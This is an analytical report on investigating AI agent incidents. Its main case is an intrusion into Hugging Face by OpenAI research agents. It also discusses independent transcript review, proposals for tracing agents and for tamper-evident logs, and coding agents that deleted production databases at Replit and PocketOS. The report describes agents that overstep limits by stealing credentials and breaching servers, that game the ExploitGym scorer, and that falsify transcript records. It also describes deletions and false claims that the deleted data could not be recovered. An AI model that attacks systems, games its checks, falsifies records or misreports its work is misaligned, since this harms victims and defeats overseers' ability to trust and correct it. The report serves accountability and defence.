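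Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight language model, for much of this work. The AgentDojo experiment showed that a model can name a source that its records do not establish. The risk of such an error is smaller when a model decodes a message, because a wrong key normally produces gibberish. According to noze, the agents' messages also contained checksums, numbers that reveal whether the data has changed. The risk is greater when the model helps separate real damage from decoys, as Hugging Face says its analysis did, because that takes judgement.

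The figure of 17,613 counts actions, whether or not they caused harm. In passages quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face says that most of the actions accomplished nothing. The count also covers only the part of the Modal machine's logs that Hugging Face recovered. Agents had other routes to Hugging Face, such as a website that takes screenshots of pages, and actions taken through those routes might appear only in the platform's own logs or in someone else's.

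Some of those other records came from two public repositories that the agents used to store material. HiddenLayer (2026), a security firm, had been monitoring them. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, which reproduces the firm's account, says that the firm catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510, including tools, command output and stolen files. The uploads cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. They are useful corroboration because the firm's systems copied them during the attack, so the agents could not change the copies by later editing or deleting the originals.

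In September, outside researchers found a much larger trail of code that the agents had stored in links on a public link-shortening site, with each link leading to the next. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how the group followed these chains and decoded more than 80,000 payloads. One early chain contained a script for scanning Hugging Face's internal network, and another referred to OpenAI's internal Artifactory. Somebody who found both in July could have suspected a connection between the companies without any private records, but could not have confirmed from the links alone that the scripts ran.

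Hugging Face told the group that it hadn't known of this list of links but already had copies of the payloads. This suggests that its reconstruction was largely complete, because a separate search should have turned up material it didn't have if it had missed a large share. However, outsiders have only the company's word that it already had the payloads.

### Access, execution and effect

OpenAI's report gives an unusually careful account of how far each act got. The main events reached quite different stages between having the means to cause an effect and causing it.

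| Event | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| A server at Hugging Face reads a file made by an agent | The server returned its own settings, including credentials; no commands of the agent's ran |
| An agent checks a method for running commands | The method would work, but the agent did not run a command with it at that time |
| Agents use that method later the same day | Agents eventually ran code on 41 production workers |
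| An agent replaces a software image in Artifactory's cache | The replacement succeeded; OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the image |
| An agent proposes a change to Hugging Face's private code | An automated check ran code from it, but the proposal closed without a merge |

The first theft happened at 04:38 on 11 July, when a dataset file made by the agent caused Hugging Face's own software to read private information and return it. This was about eleven and a half hours before OpenAI's first confirmed case of an agent running a command on Hugging Face's systems. The theft therefore does not fit neatly on a scale from presence through execution to effect, and an investigator who looked only for foreign programs on the servers would have missed it.

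Later that day, an agent confirmed that a second weakness would let it run commands, but it didn't run any. The log of such a check is good evidence that the agent had a working method, but it doesn't show that the agent had taken control of a server. Another agent used the same method soon afterwards, so in this case the distinction affects which agent did what and when, not whether the break-in happened.

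The figure of 41 refers to workers, the server processes that handle datasets. Agents installed a script on these workers that sent back details such as each worker's identity and network settings. OpenAI says the number of confirmed workers grew as more of these reports arrived. Hugging Face could check these details against its own systems, which makes the reports better evidence than an agent's claim of success. The true number may be higher than 41, because the count could miss workers whose reports never got out.

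One agent did not contact the workers itself, but it downloaded four files of output that the script had uploaded. If an investigator found those files in the agent's folder, they would show that it had received stolen data, but not that it had broken in.

The agent replaced the image, a packaged copy of software that a machine can start, as part of an attack on OpenAI's own systems. It caused Artifactory to store the agent's image under the name of a trusted one, so a machine that requested the trusted image could have received the agent's instead. OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no evidence that any workload downloaded or ran the image. This suggests that none did, if the machines record which images they start. OpenAI does not say which records it searched. Artifactory's own logs would be weak evidence, because agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory on 13 July.

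A destructive command that appears in a log may have had no effect. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that every destructive request the agent made to the company's cloud services carried a setting called DryRun, which makes the service simulate the action without carrying it out. A search of the logs for deletion requests would therefore have found some, even though those requests deleted nothing.

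OpenAI says an agent modified a private Hugging Face repository on 13 July and opened a draft proposal, which triggered an automated check. The proposal was later closed and its branch deleted. According to noze's summary, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches. Both accounts can be true if the review looked only at what was left in the repository, because only a history of events would show changes that had since been removed.

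Hugging Face seems to have softened one of its claims. In the version skybrian quotes, it says the only customer content the agent accessed was a set of challenge solutions in five datasets. In the version Schneier quotes, it says the five datasets have names and files that "suggest a connection" to the challenges and their solutions. The second wording is better if Hugging Face inferred the datasets' contents from their names.

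### The earlier activity in May

Earlier, on 26 May, OpenAI agents in a different research workload found six publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to create a repository. One agent then set up a small program on Hugging Face that forwarded requests to other websites. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this to the intrusion that Hugging Face disclosed in July.

In both May and July, agents used exposed credentials on the same platform to get around limits on their internet access. This similarity is only weak evidence of a direct link, because exposed credentials and relays are common tools. A credential, file or account that appeared in both episodes would be stronger evidence. Hugging Face could, for example, compare the six credentials from May with the 14 that agents found in July, but neither company has published such a comparison.

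An indirect connection is more plausible. OpenAI says that the research model behind most of the July intrusion trained while agents were already leaving one another messages in Artifactory. The model could have learned then to look for similar opportunities, even if no agent from May took part in July. Logs can show that two episodes shared a credential, but they are much less useful for showing that training in one period caused behaviour in another.

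Outside reviewers have not settled this point. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that the review did not cover the earlier incidents in training.

### Seven hundred agents and shared credentials

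Hugging Face's reconstruction describes the intruder as "an autonomous AI agent" driven by several OpenAI models. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the improvised message board in Artifactory and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Redwood Research's account says OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Hugging Face could easily have mistaken many attackers for one because they used the same base, the same storage and often the same credentials.

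A credential normally helps an investigator identify who did something, but it can't distinguish between suspects who all have it. At 04:38 on 11 July, an agent obtained credentials from inside Hugging Face, and at 05:04 they were on the message board. If Hugging Face's log showed someone using one of them at 04:50, the entry would be strong evidence against the run that obtained it, unless another run had obtained it separately. The same entry at 05:10 would point equally to every run that had read the board, so its likelihood ratio among those runs would be 1.

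OpenAI had created part of this problem. Many of its research workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, so Artifactory's login records did not show which workload had logged in. OpenAI removed this credential from new workloads after the failure in early July. But according to Willison, on 8 July agents found another way to leave messages, through a part of Artifactory that required no login.

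The agents also shared tools and techniques. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found a stolen signing key and the code to use it, which earlier agents had left in Artifactory. They used these to make themselves administrators. An investigator who recognised the code and attributed the new attack to the code's original author would have blamed the wrong run and the wrong model.

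Fetterman (2026) suggests in *The Great Escape* that the labels the agents gave their own work are another clue. The labels can reveal how the group divided its work, but a label is weak evidence against any one agent, because the agent chose it and others could copy it.

OpenAI could often do better because it had a transcript for each run. For example, it reports that one agent using the model GPT-5.6 took a Hugging Face credential from the message board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. An investigator could check this by matching the tool call in the transcript to Hugging Face's log. The match is much stronger if the request contains something unique to that run, such as a randomly named file. This check depends on how complete and accurate the transcripts are.

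All 700 agents were OpenAI's, so Hugging Face did not need to tell them apart to know which company to contact. But OpenAI had to in order to find out which models had taken part, which tasks had led to the intrusion, and whether any of the agents were still running.

The agents used other people's accounts, so tracing the attack to an account's owner would have led to another victim. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that agents accessed four accounts on four outside services during the incident. They used one as a relay and one for storage, and only read from the other two.

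### A proposal for tracing agents to their owners

The connection on 20 July depended on a good deal of luck. OpenAI had found the right account, the credentials were still in it, and Hugging Face recognised them. *Who Owns This Agent?*, the proposal to trace agents with planted markers, cites the case as an example of a more general gap in what each party can see. A victim can see what an agent does but not the account behind it, while the vendor hosting the model can see the account and the text that goes into the model but not what the agent does elsewhere.

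The markers let the two sides compare records. An authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, plants several of them on the victim's behalf, and the vendor searches for sessions in the given time window that contain enough of them.

The simplest marker is an unusual string of text, such as a made-up reference number. A code of six random letters and digits has 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible values. If ten million model calls fell within the time window and each contained one random code of this kind, the expected number of accidental matches would be about 0.005. With two such codes, an accidental match on both would be so unlikely that an investigator could ignore the possibility.

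A malicious operator can defeat this by having software rewrite everything before the model sees it. For such cases, the proposal uses features of the content that the agent needs for its task, such as the topic and tone of a phone call or the subject and layout of a web page. Removing them would also keep the agent from doing its job. The researchers tested both kinds of marker on agents that communicate with people, browse the web or carry out hacking tasks. They report that text strings gave near-perfect detection when the operator was not trying to evade them, and that the content features remained detectable despite attempts to disguise them. They also report that vendors could run the searches at the scale of a large service.

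But ordinary features are less distinctive than random codes. If one call in a thousand matches a chosen combination by chance, and there are 100,000 calls in the window, about 100 unrelated calls would match. The authority would need to look for a session that matched several combinations. That works well if the matches are independent, but a customer-service agent that handles one angry complaint about a late delivery probably handles many, so an unrelated session could also match several combinations.

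The proposal covers only models that a vendor hosts, because an operator who runs an open-weight model on its own machines leaves no vendor log to search. It also depends on the vendor keeping logs, searching them honestly and not warning the operator.

Hugging Face would have found it difficult to use the protocol while the agents were still active. It could have planted markers in the files they were reading from its servers, but it would have had to let the intrusion continue until an agent read one, while the agents collected more credentials. The agents also used scripts to process much of what they took, so a marker in a file that a script copied, encrypted and stored might never have entered a model's input.

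If an agent had read the marker, it might have posted it on the message board, and OpenAI's search could then have returned hundreds of runs. The earliest match would have been the best place to start. OpenAI would also have had to search its internal tests. The protocol assumes that the vendor's logs link each model call to an account, and a search of only customers' accounts would have found nothing.

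A search could also find the wrong account. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused to process the attack commands. According to noze, these models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. If the submitted material had contained a marker, a search by Anthropic could have found it in an account belonging to Hugging Face's own investigators. The narrow time window is meant to exclude such later copies, but it would work less well if investigators were analysing the attack while it was still going on.

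## How far the agents' own records could be trusted

OpenAI could trace many of the actions at Hugging Face to particular runs because it had the transcripts. But many of the agents aimed to change those transcripts, and some had taken control of parts of the machines they ran on. In July and August 2026, three outside researchers investigated what the agents had done and why, and tested how complete and accurate the records were.

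### Six days with OpenAI's data

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that METR and Redwood Research would assess its models' behaviour and that the assessment would inform OpenAI's own technical report. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research then made three two-day visits to OpenAI. They interviewed about nine of its researchers and worked mainly from two sources.

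One source was a copy of the message board the agents had improvised in Artifactory. It had about 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files that agents had split up to post. Wijk and colleagues identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and believe the unclassified entries contain enough others to bring the combined total above 70,000. The other source was about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (fragments of words) long. These included the models' full reasoning, which outside investigators rarely see.

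The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all of its data came from 7 July or later. It examined the agents' actions, reasoning, collaboration and attempts at concealment. It did not assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. In return, the researchers could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two sides could not agree on how to describe. They reported no such removals beyond those marked in the text. But OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim passages of reasoning, while the private version had over 100. The researchers paraphrased others, so readers often have to trust their interpretation of an agent's words.

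### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of the Modal machine or of Hugging Face's internal systems. This is a sensible way to find attackers quickly, but it can't show how common attacking was, because most transcripts picked for mentioning an attack will contain one, whatever the other agents were doing. The search could also miss an attacker whose transcript lacked the expected words.

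To estimate how much was missing, the researchers took 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers traced only three of these to the 285 transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. The first set of transcripts therefore contained only about 25% to 30% of the attack activity.

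OpenAI had earlier decided against assembling a broader dataset because it would take too long. After the researchers wrote in their second draft that they might be missing important events, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts. These were all the ExploitGym transcripts from two models between 7 and 13 July that contained the board's location followed by the letters agents used to start their messages. The internal research model had produced 1,074 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol the other 122. Some of the 1,196 were already in the first set.

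The new rule did not depend on whether an agent had attacked anyone, so the proportion of attackers in this set is meaningful, but only for agents that found the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the set provides no information about those that never found the board. The set would also miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face using only other channels, or one that ran on a third model.

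The larger set let the researchers correct at least one basic misunderstanding. They had taken "PHASEONE", which appeared often on the board, to be a phase of a project, but it was part of the name of an agent that had assigned work to many of the others.

### Tracing messages to their authors

The researchers tested the larger set by drawing another 100 random messages, leaving out file fragments. They had an AI agent search the transcripts for the command that had written each message. It found the exact command for 93. For six more, it found the probable author but not the command, and for one it found neither. (The itemised table lists seven messages in the middle group, so it seems to count one twice.)

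The incomplete matches help show what was wrong with the transcripts. Three of the messages appeared between half an hour and about three and a half hours after the author's transcript stopped. Two came from an agent whose container, the isolated environment it worked in, had reset and lost the record of the agent's recent activity. In its reasoning, this agent noted that the board had messages from it that it did not remember sending.

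Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents in the dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. The first conclusion is slightly too strong for a sample of this size. If the true figure were exactly 95%, about one sample in 27 would still give a result at least this high. The 93 exact matches are compatible with a true figure from about 86% to 97%. A separate estimate, based on how often containers reset, puts the share of the agents' activity erased by resets at 3–4%, which is consistent with that range.

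This test compares the transcripts with the board, so it cannot detect activity missing from both. For example, some agents exchanged files through outside services, and those exchanges left no message to trace.

Agents could also have changed the board itself before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster that ran Artifactory. The researchers saw agents try and fail to edit or delete messages before 14 July. They could not rule out later changes because they did not have the transcripts of the agents that took over the cluster.

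Tracing also helped to establish which agent was behind each name. Any agent could post under any name, and one admitted on 13 July that it had accidentally impersonated another. Once the researchers had nearly all the transcripts, they could match names to runs, and found that a name usually referred to one agent.

### Reconstructing the times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, although some runs lasted for days. OpenAI said recovering all the action times was not feasible in the time available. The researchers therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by asking the computer for the date, and spaced the actions between two such moments evenly. If an agent saw the time at 10:00 and again at 10:10, with nine actions in between, they would place those actions a minute apart.

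The method was tested by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was wrong by about nine hours. The test overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster, so the hidden one usually had a close neighbour.

OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions. For ten of these, the researchers had a clock reading from the transcript, and all ten readings were correct to within seconds. The other ten were estimates, correct to within a few minutes. This test is small, but it is the only one that compared the reconstruction with times from outside the transcripts.

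Timing errors of a few minutes hardly affect a graph of how many agents joined the attack each hour. They matter more when an investigator wants to know which agent used a credential first. On 11 July, a stolen Hugging Face credential appeared on the board 26 minutes after the theft. A typical error would leave the order of those events clear, but an error of several hours would not. The researchers had this problem with one apparent case of transcript tampering, which seemed to predate the board. They now think that the time or the order was wrong, or that the case was not tampering.

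### What counted as joining the attack

GPT-5.6 Sol estimated that about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack. The researchers had it read all the transcripts in sections and mark any passage where an agent attacked Hugging Face or clearly supported the attack. An agent counted even if it only searched the web for exposed Hugging Face credentials, so most of the 700 may never have run a command on Hugging Face's servers.

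Wijk and colleagues do not give an error rate for this count, but moderate errors would not change it much. Suppose that GPT-5.6 Sol missed 10% of the agents that joined and wrongly included 10% of those that did not. If 725 agents had really joined, it would count:

$$0.9\times 725+0.1\times 475=700$$

The estimate is this stable because joining was common. False alarms are a much bigger problem for rare behaviour. When AISI searched its old transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human, GPT-5.6 Sol returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.

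Other figures suggest that joining was common. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it, although some may have done so only briefly. The figure for all 1,200 agents is lower, at 58%, probably in part because some runs ended before the attack got going. Another OpenAI model classified about 60% of the messages and files on the board by the afternoon of 11 July as related to the attack. These figures are not fully independent, since they all rely on OpenAI's models to read the same records.

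### Mistakes by the AI readers

Three researchers could not read so much text in six days, so they used about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers checked what they could, but say they had to defer to the agents to a substantial extent.

The AI readers made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the false records that a later search found, and the later search also missed some known cases.

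GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it sound harmless. The AI reader did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reader then suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too concerning, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change, though they had no authority to do so.

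Using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the evidence also created a conflict of interest, because it was one of the two models involved in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents. The researchers found no deliberate misreporting but were not confident that they would have detected it. Hugging Face had avoided this problem by using GLM-5.2 to analyse its own logs.

The researchers believe that a human with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they also say that the investigation would have been infeasible without AI in the time they had. Some results are less doubtful than others because they are easy to check. If an AI reader claims to have found the command that posted a message, a person can look for the message's text in the command. A claim about why an agent did something is much harder to check, since this may require reading a long stretch of the transcript.

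### False records in the transcripts

Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts contained some false tool-call records. The false records they found were all small tests that were easy to spot. They looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but could not rule it out.

OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. This and the researchers' finding could both be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts the researchers received, but neither report establishes whether they are.

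In these runs, even tool results were not always reliable evidence of what an agent had done. The false records barely affect an estimate of how many agents joined the attack, because that estimate draws on many passages in many transcripts. They matter more when a conclusion depends on a single command.

In that case, an investigator needs a matching entry in the victim's log. The agent's message on the board announcing its success would not be corroboration. Another agent's transcript might not be either, if that agent had only read the announcement.

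Gaps in a transcript also limit how far it can clear an agent. The search failed to find the exact command for seven of the 100 messages. If commands that attacked Hugging Face went missing equally often, the transcript of an agent that had issued one would lack it about 7% of the time. Not finding the command would then favour innocence by a factor of at most 1/0.07, or about 14. That is useful evidence, but a matching entry in Hugging Face's log could easily outweigh it.

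In the cases the researchers saw, when agents reasoned about changing their transcripts, the aim was to fool the test's automated scorer, not human investigators. This may be one reason the record of the attack survived so well. An agent that expected a human investigation might have hidden different things.

### Why the agents wanted Hugging Face's data

Hugging Face gave no motive for the attack in its first disclosure. After Hugging Face's later reconstruction, Fortune reported that the agents had been searching the company's datasets for answers that would let them pass ExploitGym. OpenAI also described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

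To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string. Within about four hours of the first message on the board, agents had found a way to produce the correct strings without doing the tasks, according to Wijk and colleagues' summary. But they believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI was not doing this. The agents hoped Hugging Face might have the scorer's code, or records of earlier runs that would show how it worked.

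The researchers had an AI read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour on 11 July and label each agent's motives, allowing more than one per agent. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When it had to choose one main motive, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate.

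It is hard to tell from Hugging Face's logs whether the agents were looking for answers or trying to understand the scorer, because either motive would have led them to open datasets connected with the test. Their choice of files is therefore good evidence that they were interested in the test, but it is about equally likely under either motive.

The transcripts contain the agents' stated reasons, which may not be their real ones. The agents had also been reading one another's messages, so their 97 similar explanations are not independent evidence. OpenAI had the same transcripts and still emphasised the search for solutions.

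Some facts besides the stated reasons support the researchers' view. The agents already had a way to produce the correct strings, so they had little need to steal them. Many also had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its internal tests, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. An impossible task has no genuine solution to steal, though an agent might still look for one.

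Hugging Face was therefore probably right that the agents were looking for answers, but this was only part of the explanation. The other part matters for preventing similar attacks, because keeping solutions off the internet would not have removed the agents' interest in the scorer.

### Objections to the investigation's terms

OpenAI chose the period, supplied the data and could redact the report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The formal scope began on 26 June, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the restart on 7 July.

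These limits excluded the earlier incidents in training and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigation therefore can't show whether the behaviour in July was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI should have stopped it sooner.

The message test provides some protection against selective disclosure, because the researchers should have found more messages without an author if OpenAI had withheld many relevant transcripts. The test is less reliable for detecting changes within a transcript. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the researchers saw no sign that it had, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

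Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an "excellent precedent" for independent investigations. They took no payment apart from the free credit. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. These concerns influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

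Readers have some reason to believe the investigators. They disagreed with OpenAI about the main motive, reported finding false records that OpenAI's report does not clearly acknowledge, and kept pressing for more data after OpenAI initially declined to assemble it. But an investigator who can be refused access next time may soften a conclusion without OpenAI asking for any change, and outsiders would have no way to detect this.

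The researchers also published an account of what they knew after each visit. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that dated corrections to public reports preserve a record of what organisations knew, what changed and why. The researchers' account shows that they made the finding about false records only once they had the larger dataset.

### Records that agents cannot rewrite

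An investigator would be better placed if something outside the agents' control had recorded their actions as they happened. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for this, to address the problem that the agents under suspicion produce the record. Separate programs, called witnesses, would record every model call, tool call, message between agents, write to memory and delegation of work. The agents could not instruct the witnesses or obtain the keys the witnesses use to sign their entries.

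Each witness would also link its entries in a hash chain, in which each entry's fingerprint depends on the one before it:

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,m_i)$$

Here, $m_i$ is the new entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous fingerprint, and $H$ is the function that computes a fingerprint from the two joined. If someone later changes entry 50, its fingerprint and every later one change too. Somebody who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the witness must regularly publish a fingerprint where that person cannot edit it.

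A valid chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since the witness published the fingerprints, but not that the entries were true to begin with. If a witness had accepted one of the false tool results from July, the chain would have preserved it. To prevent this, the witness would have to observe the real command and result from outside the environment the agent could alter.

A chain also does not show that the record is complete. HANSARD would number the entries in each channel, so that a jump from 812 to 814 would reveal a missing one. This would help detect gaps in the middle of a transcript, such as those left by container resets. A missing entry at the end is harder to notice because no later number follows it.

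Numbering works only for channels that someone thought to monitor. Before the summer of 2026, few people would have listed folder names in a software store as a way for agents to communicate. A witness for tool calls should still have recorded the commands that created the folders, but an investigator would have had to recognise the folder names as messages.

A dishonest operator could also make its witnesses omit or invent events. Sardianos and colleagues accept that no design can prevent this within a single organisation. They propose that each organisation publish its fingerprints continuously and keep the contents private unless a legal process requires disclosure. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had done this in July, each could have shown that it had not adjusted its records after seeing the other's timeline.

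### HANSARD's levels of proof

Sardianos and colleagues also limit what an investigator may conclude from each kind of record.

| Level | Evidence | What an investigator may claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A narrative based on the record | Only a hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed record from one witness, with proof that it is unaltered and complete | A description of what the witness recorded |
| E2 | E1, plus replays that test what would have happened otherwise | That something caused the harm |
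| E3 | E2, plus independent witnesses in separate organisations | That a particular person or organisation was behind it |

An operator that had not arranged sealed recording in advance could never get above E0. This standard is too strict for judging the evidence. Under it, the claim that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face would still be only a hypothesis, even though OpenAI's admission and the matches between the two companies' records make it very likely without any replay. The levels are more useful as a goal for people designing recording systems, who can still decide what to record.

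The replays at level E2 are meant to deal with harm that many agents could have caused. Suppose that agents A and B both want a private file. A takes it, but B would have taken it a minute later if A had not. Removing either agent alone would not have prevented the theft. Sardianos and colleagues worry that someone could deliberately spread an act across interchangeable agents in this way, so that no single agent seems to have mattered.

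They propose a number, $\rho$, to reveal this. Let $v(S)$ be the reduction in the probability of harm when the investigator replays the events without the agents in group $S$. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the group of all the agents, then:

$$\rho=\frac{v(\mathcal{A})-\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}v(\{a\})}{v(\mathcal{A})}$$

In the example, removing either agent alone would not prevent the theft, but removing both would. So $\rho=(1-0-0)/1=1$, which indicates that the harm depended on the group and not on any one member. If the theft had required both agents, removing either would have prevented it, and $\rho$ would be $(1-1-1)/1=-1$.

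To find out which agent caused the theft, the investigator would repeat the replay with B's actions kept as they were. Removing A would then prevent the theft, so A counts as a cause. The Shapley value, a separate calculation, divides responsibility according to how much removing each agent adds to the effect of removing the others. It would assign A and B half each, even though only A took the file. Sardianos and colleagues report causes and responsibility separately, as an investigator would need to do in a case like this.

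Nobody has tested whether these calculations work on real incidents. Sardianos and colleagues describe HANSARD as "an architecture, not a system" and present no experiments. They do not know how many resources the recording and replays would take, or what value of $\rho$ should cause concern. Many ordinary systems have spare agents in case one fails, and these systems would look suspicious by the same measure. Hash chains and public append-only logs are better established, but for other purposes, such as monitoring the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

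OpenAI has tested a more limited safeguard, a model that reviews certain tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments on some of the July runs, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This might have stopped much of the attack, but it would not by itself have given investigators a record of what happened after a call was approved.

Replays would have been particularly difficult in July. They require the same model version, its settings and every tool response, and Sardianos and colleagues would not allow a causal claim if the provider might have changed the model without notice. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted access to it. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant Wijk and colleagues could not run the model.

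## Whether the agent, its user or its operator was responsible

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had more than a thousand transcripts. But when an agent deletes a small company's data or attacks someone's reputation, outsiders usually have only screenshots, the agent's own explanation and a statement from a person or company that may share the blame. These sources are often consistent about what happened but not about who decided to do it.

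### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code for its users. He had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning the agent should change nothing. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent still wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

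Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that a Replit agent in development had deleted data from the production (live) database, according to SFist (2025). This is good evidence, because Replit could check its own systems and had no reason to admit a fault that didn't exist. Masad didn't name the command or the credentials the agent used, but he promised to separate development databases from production ones, which suggests that the agent's access for building the application also covered the live data.

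The agent's own statements varied in how well they held up.

| What the Replit agent said | What other evidence showed |
|---|---|
| It had deleted the database | Masad confirmed the deletion |
| It had "panicked" and made a "catastrophic failure of judgment" | Nothing that could confirm or refute it |
| Nobody could undo the deletion | Lemkin tried a rollback and got the data back |

The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that also covered database changes. According to the software blogger Vanlightly, Lemkin at first seemed to believe the agent, but then went against its advice and recovered the data. The agent was therefore right about the deletion but wrong about whether the data still existed.

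In the second case, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. (A report in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as Friday 25 April, but that Friday was the 24th.) The company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials did not match.

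According to the public record, the agent sent one request to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, to delete a storage volume that held the production database and its recent backups. The agent used an access token that it had found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and had not realised that it also allowed deletions.

Railway's log should therefore contain a valid request made with a PocketOS token. That entry alone would not show whether an agent or an employee sent the request. Cursor's transcript could show that the agent sent it, if it contained a tool call with the same volume identifier at the same second. The transcript could also show whether the agent searched the files for a token after hitting the credential error, as PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says it did.

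Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, announced that the agent had "Confessed in Writing". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to be cautious because some of the details came from the chatbot, and reported that PocketOS eventually recovered the data. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) says that Railway's chief executive helped restore it within an hour of joining the online discussion. The deletion request had succeeded in cutting PocketOS off from its data, but Railway must still have had a usable copy.

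### What an agent's confession is worth

A language model answers a question about its past actions as it answers any other, by generating text that fits its input. If that input includes the session transcript, the model can correctly report which commands it sent. It may also be able to read its earlier reasoning, but that reasoning can leave out what shaped the decision. A person might naturally write "I panicked" after a disaster at work, so a model trained on human writing may produce the same phrase whatever led to the deletion.

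The wording of the question matters too. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin asked the agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The question already included the act, the lack of permission and the freeze, so the agent could agree to all three without checking anything.

Suppose a model accepts blame in 95% of cases where it is at fault and in 60% of cases where it isn't. (These figures are invented.) The likelihood ratio of a confession is then 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. If the investigator had thought there was a 50% chance that the agent was at fault, the confession would raise that only to about 61%.

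An investigator could estimate how often the model confesses to things it didn't do by copying the session up to a point before the deletion and making the same accusation there, where it would be false. If the model confessed again, its original confession would be very weak evidence. The investigator could also ask an open question, such as which commands changed the database that day, and compare the answer with the database server's log. Police similarly keep a detail of a crime secret to see if a suspect can supply it.

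An agent's correction may be impossible to check, even if it seems sincere. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) covers 395 claims that agents made to real developers and then admitted were wrong or unsupported when challenged. For 56 of these, the researchers could not classify the error because the records did not show the relevant state of the work.

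But an admission can be a useful lead. In one of these conversations, an agent said that it had fixed an application whose database tables were missing. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user challenged it, the agent re-examined its code and found that the code was discarding every database instruction because each block began with a comment. Anyone could check this explanation by reading the code, without relying on the agent's word.

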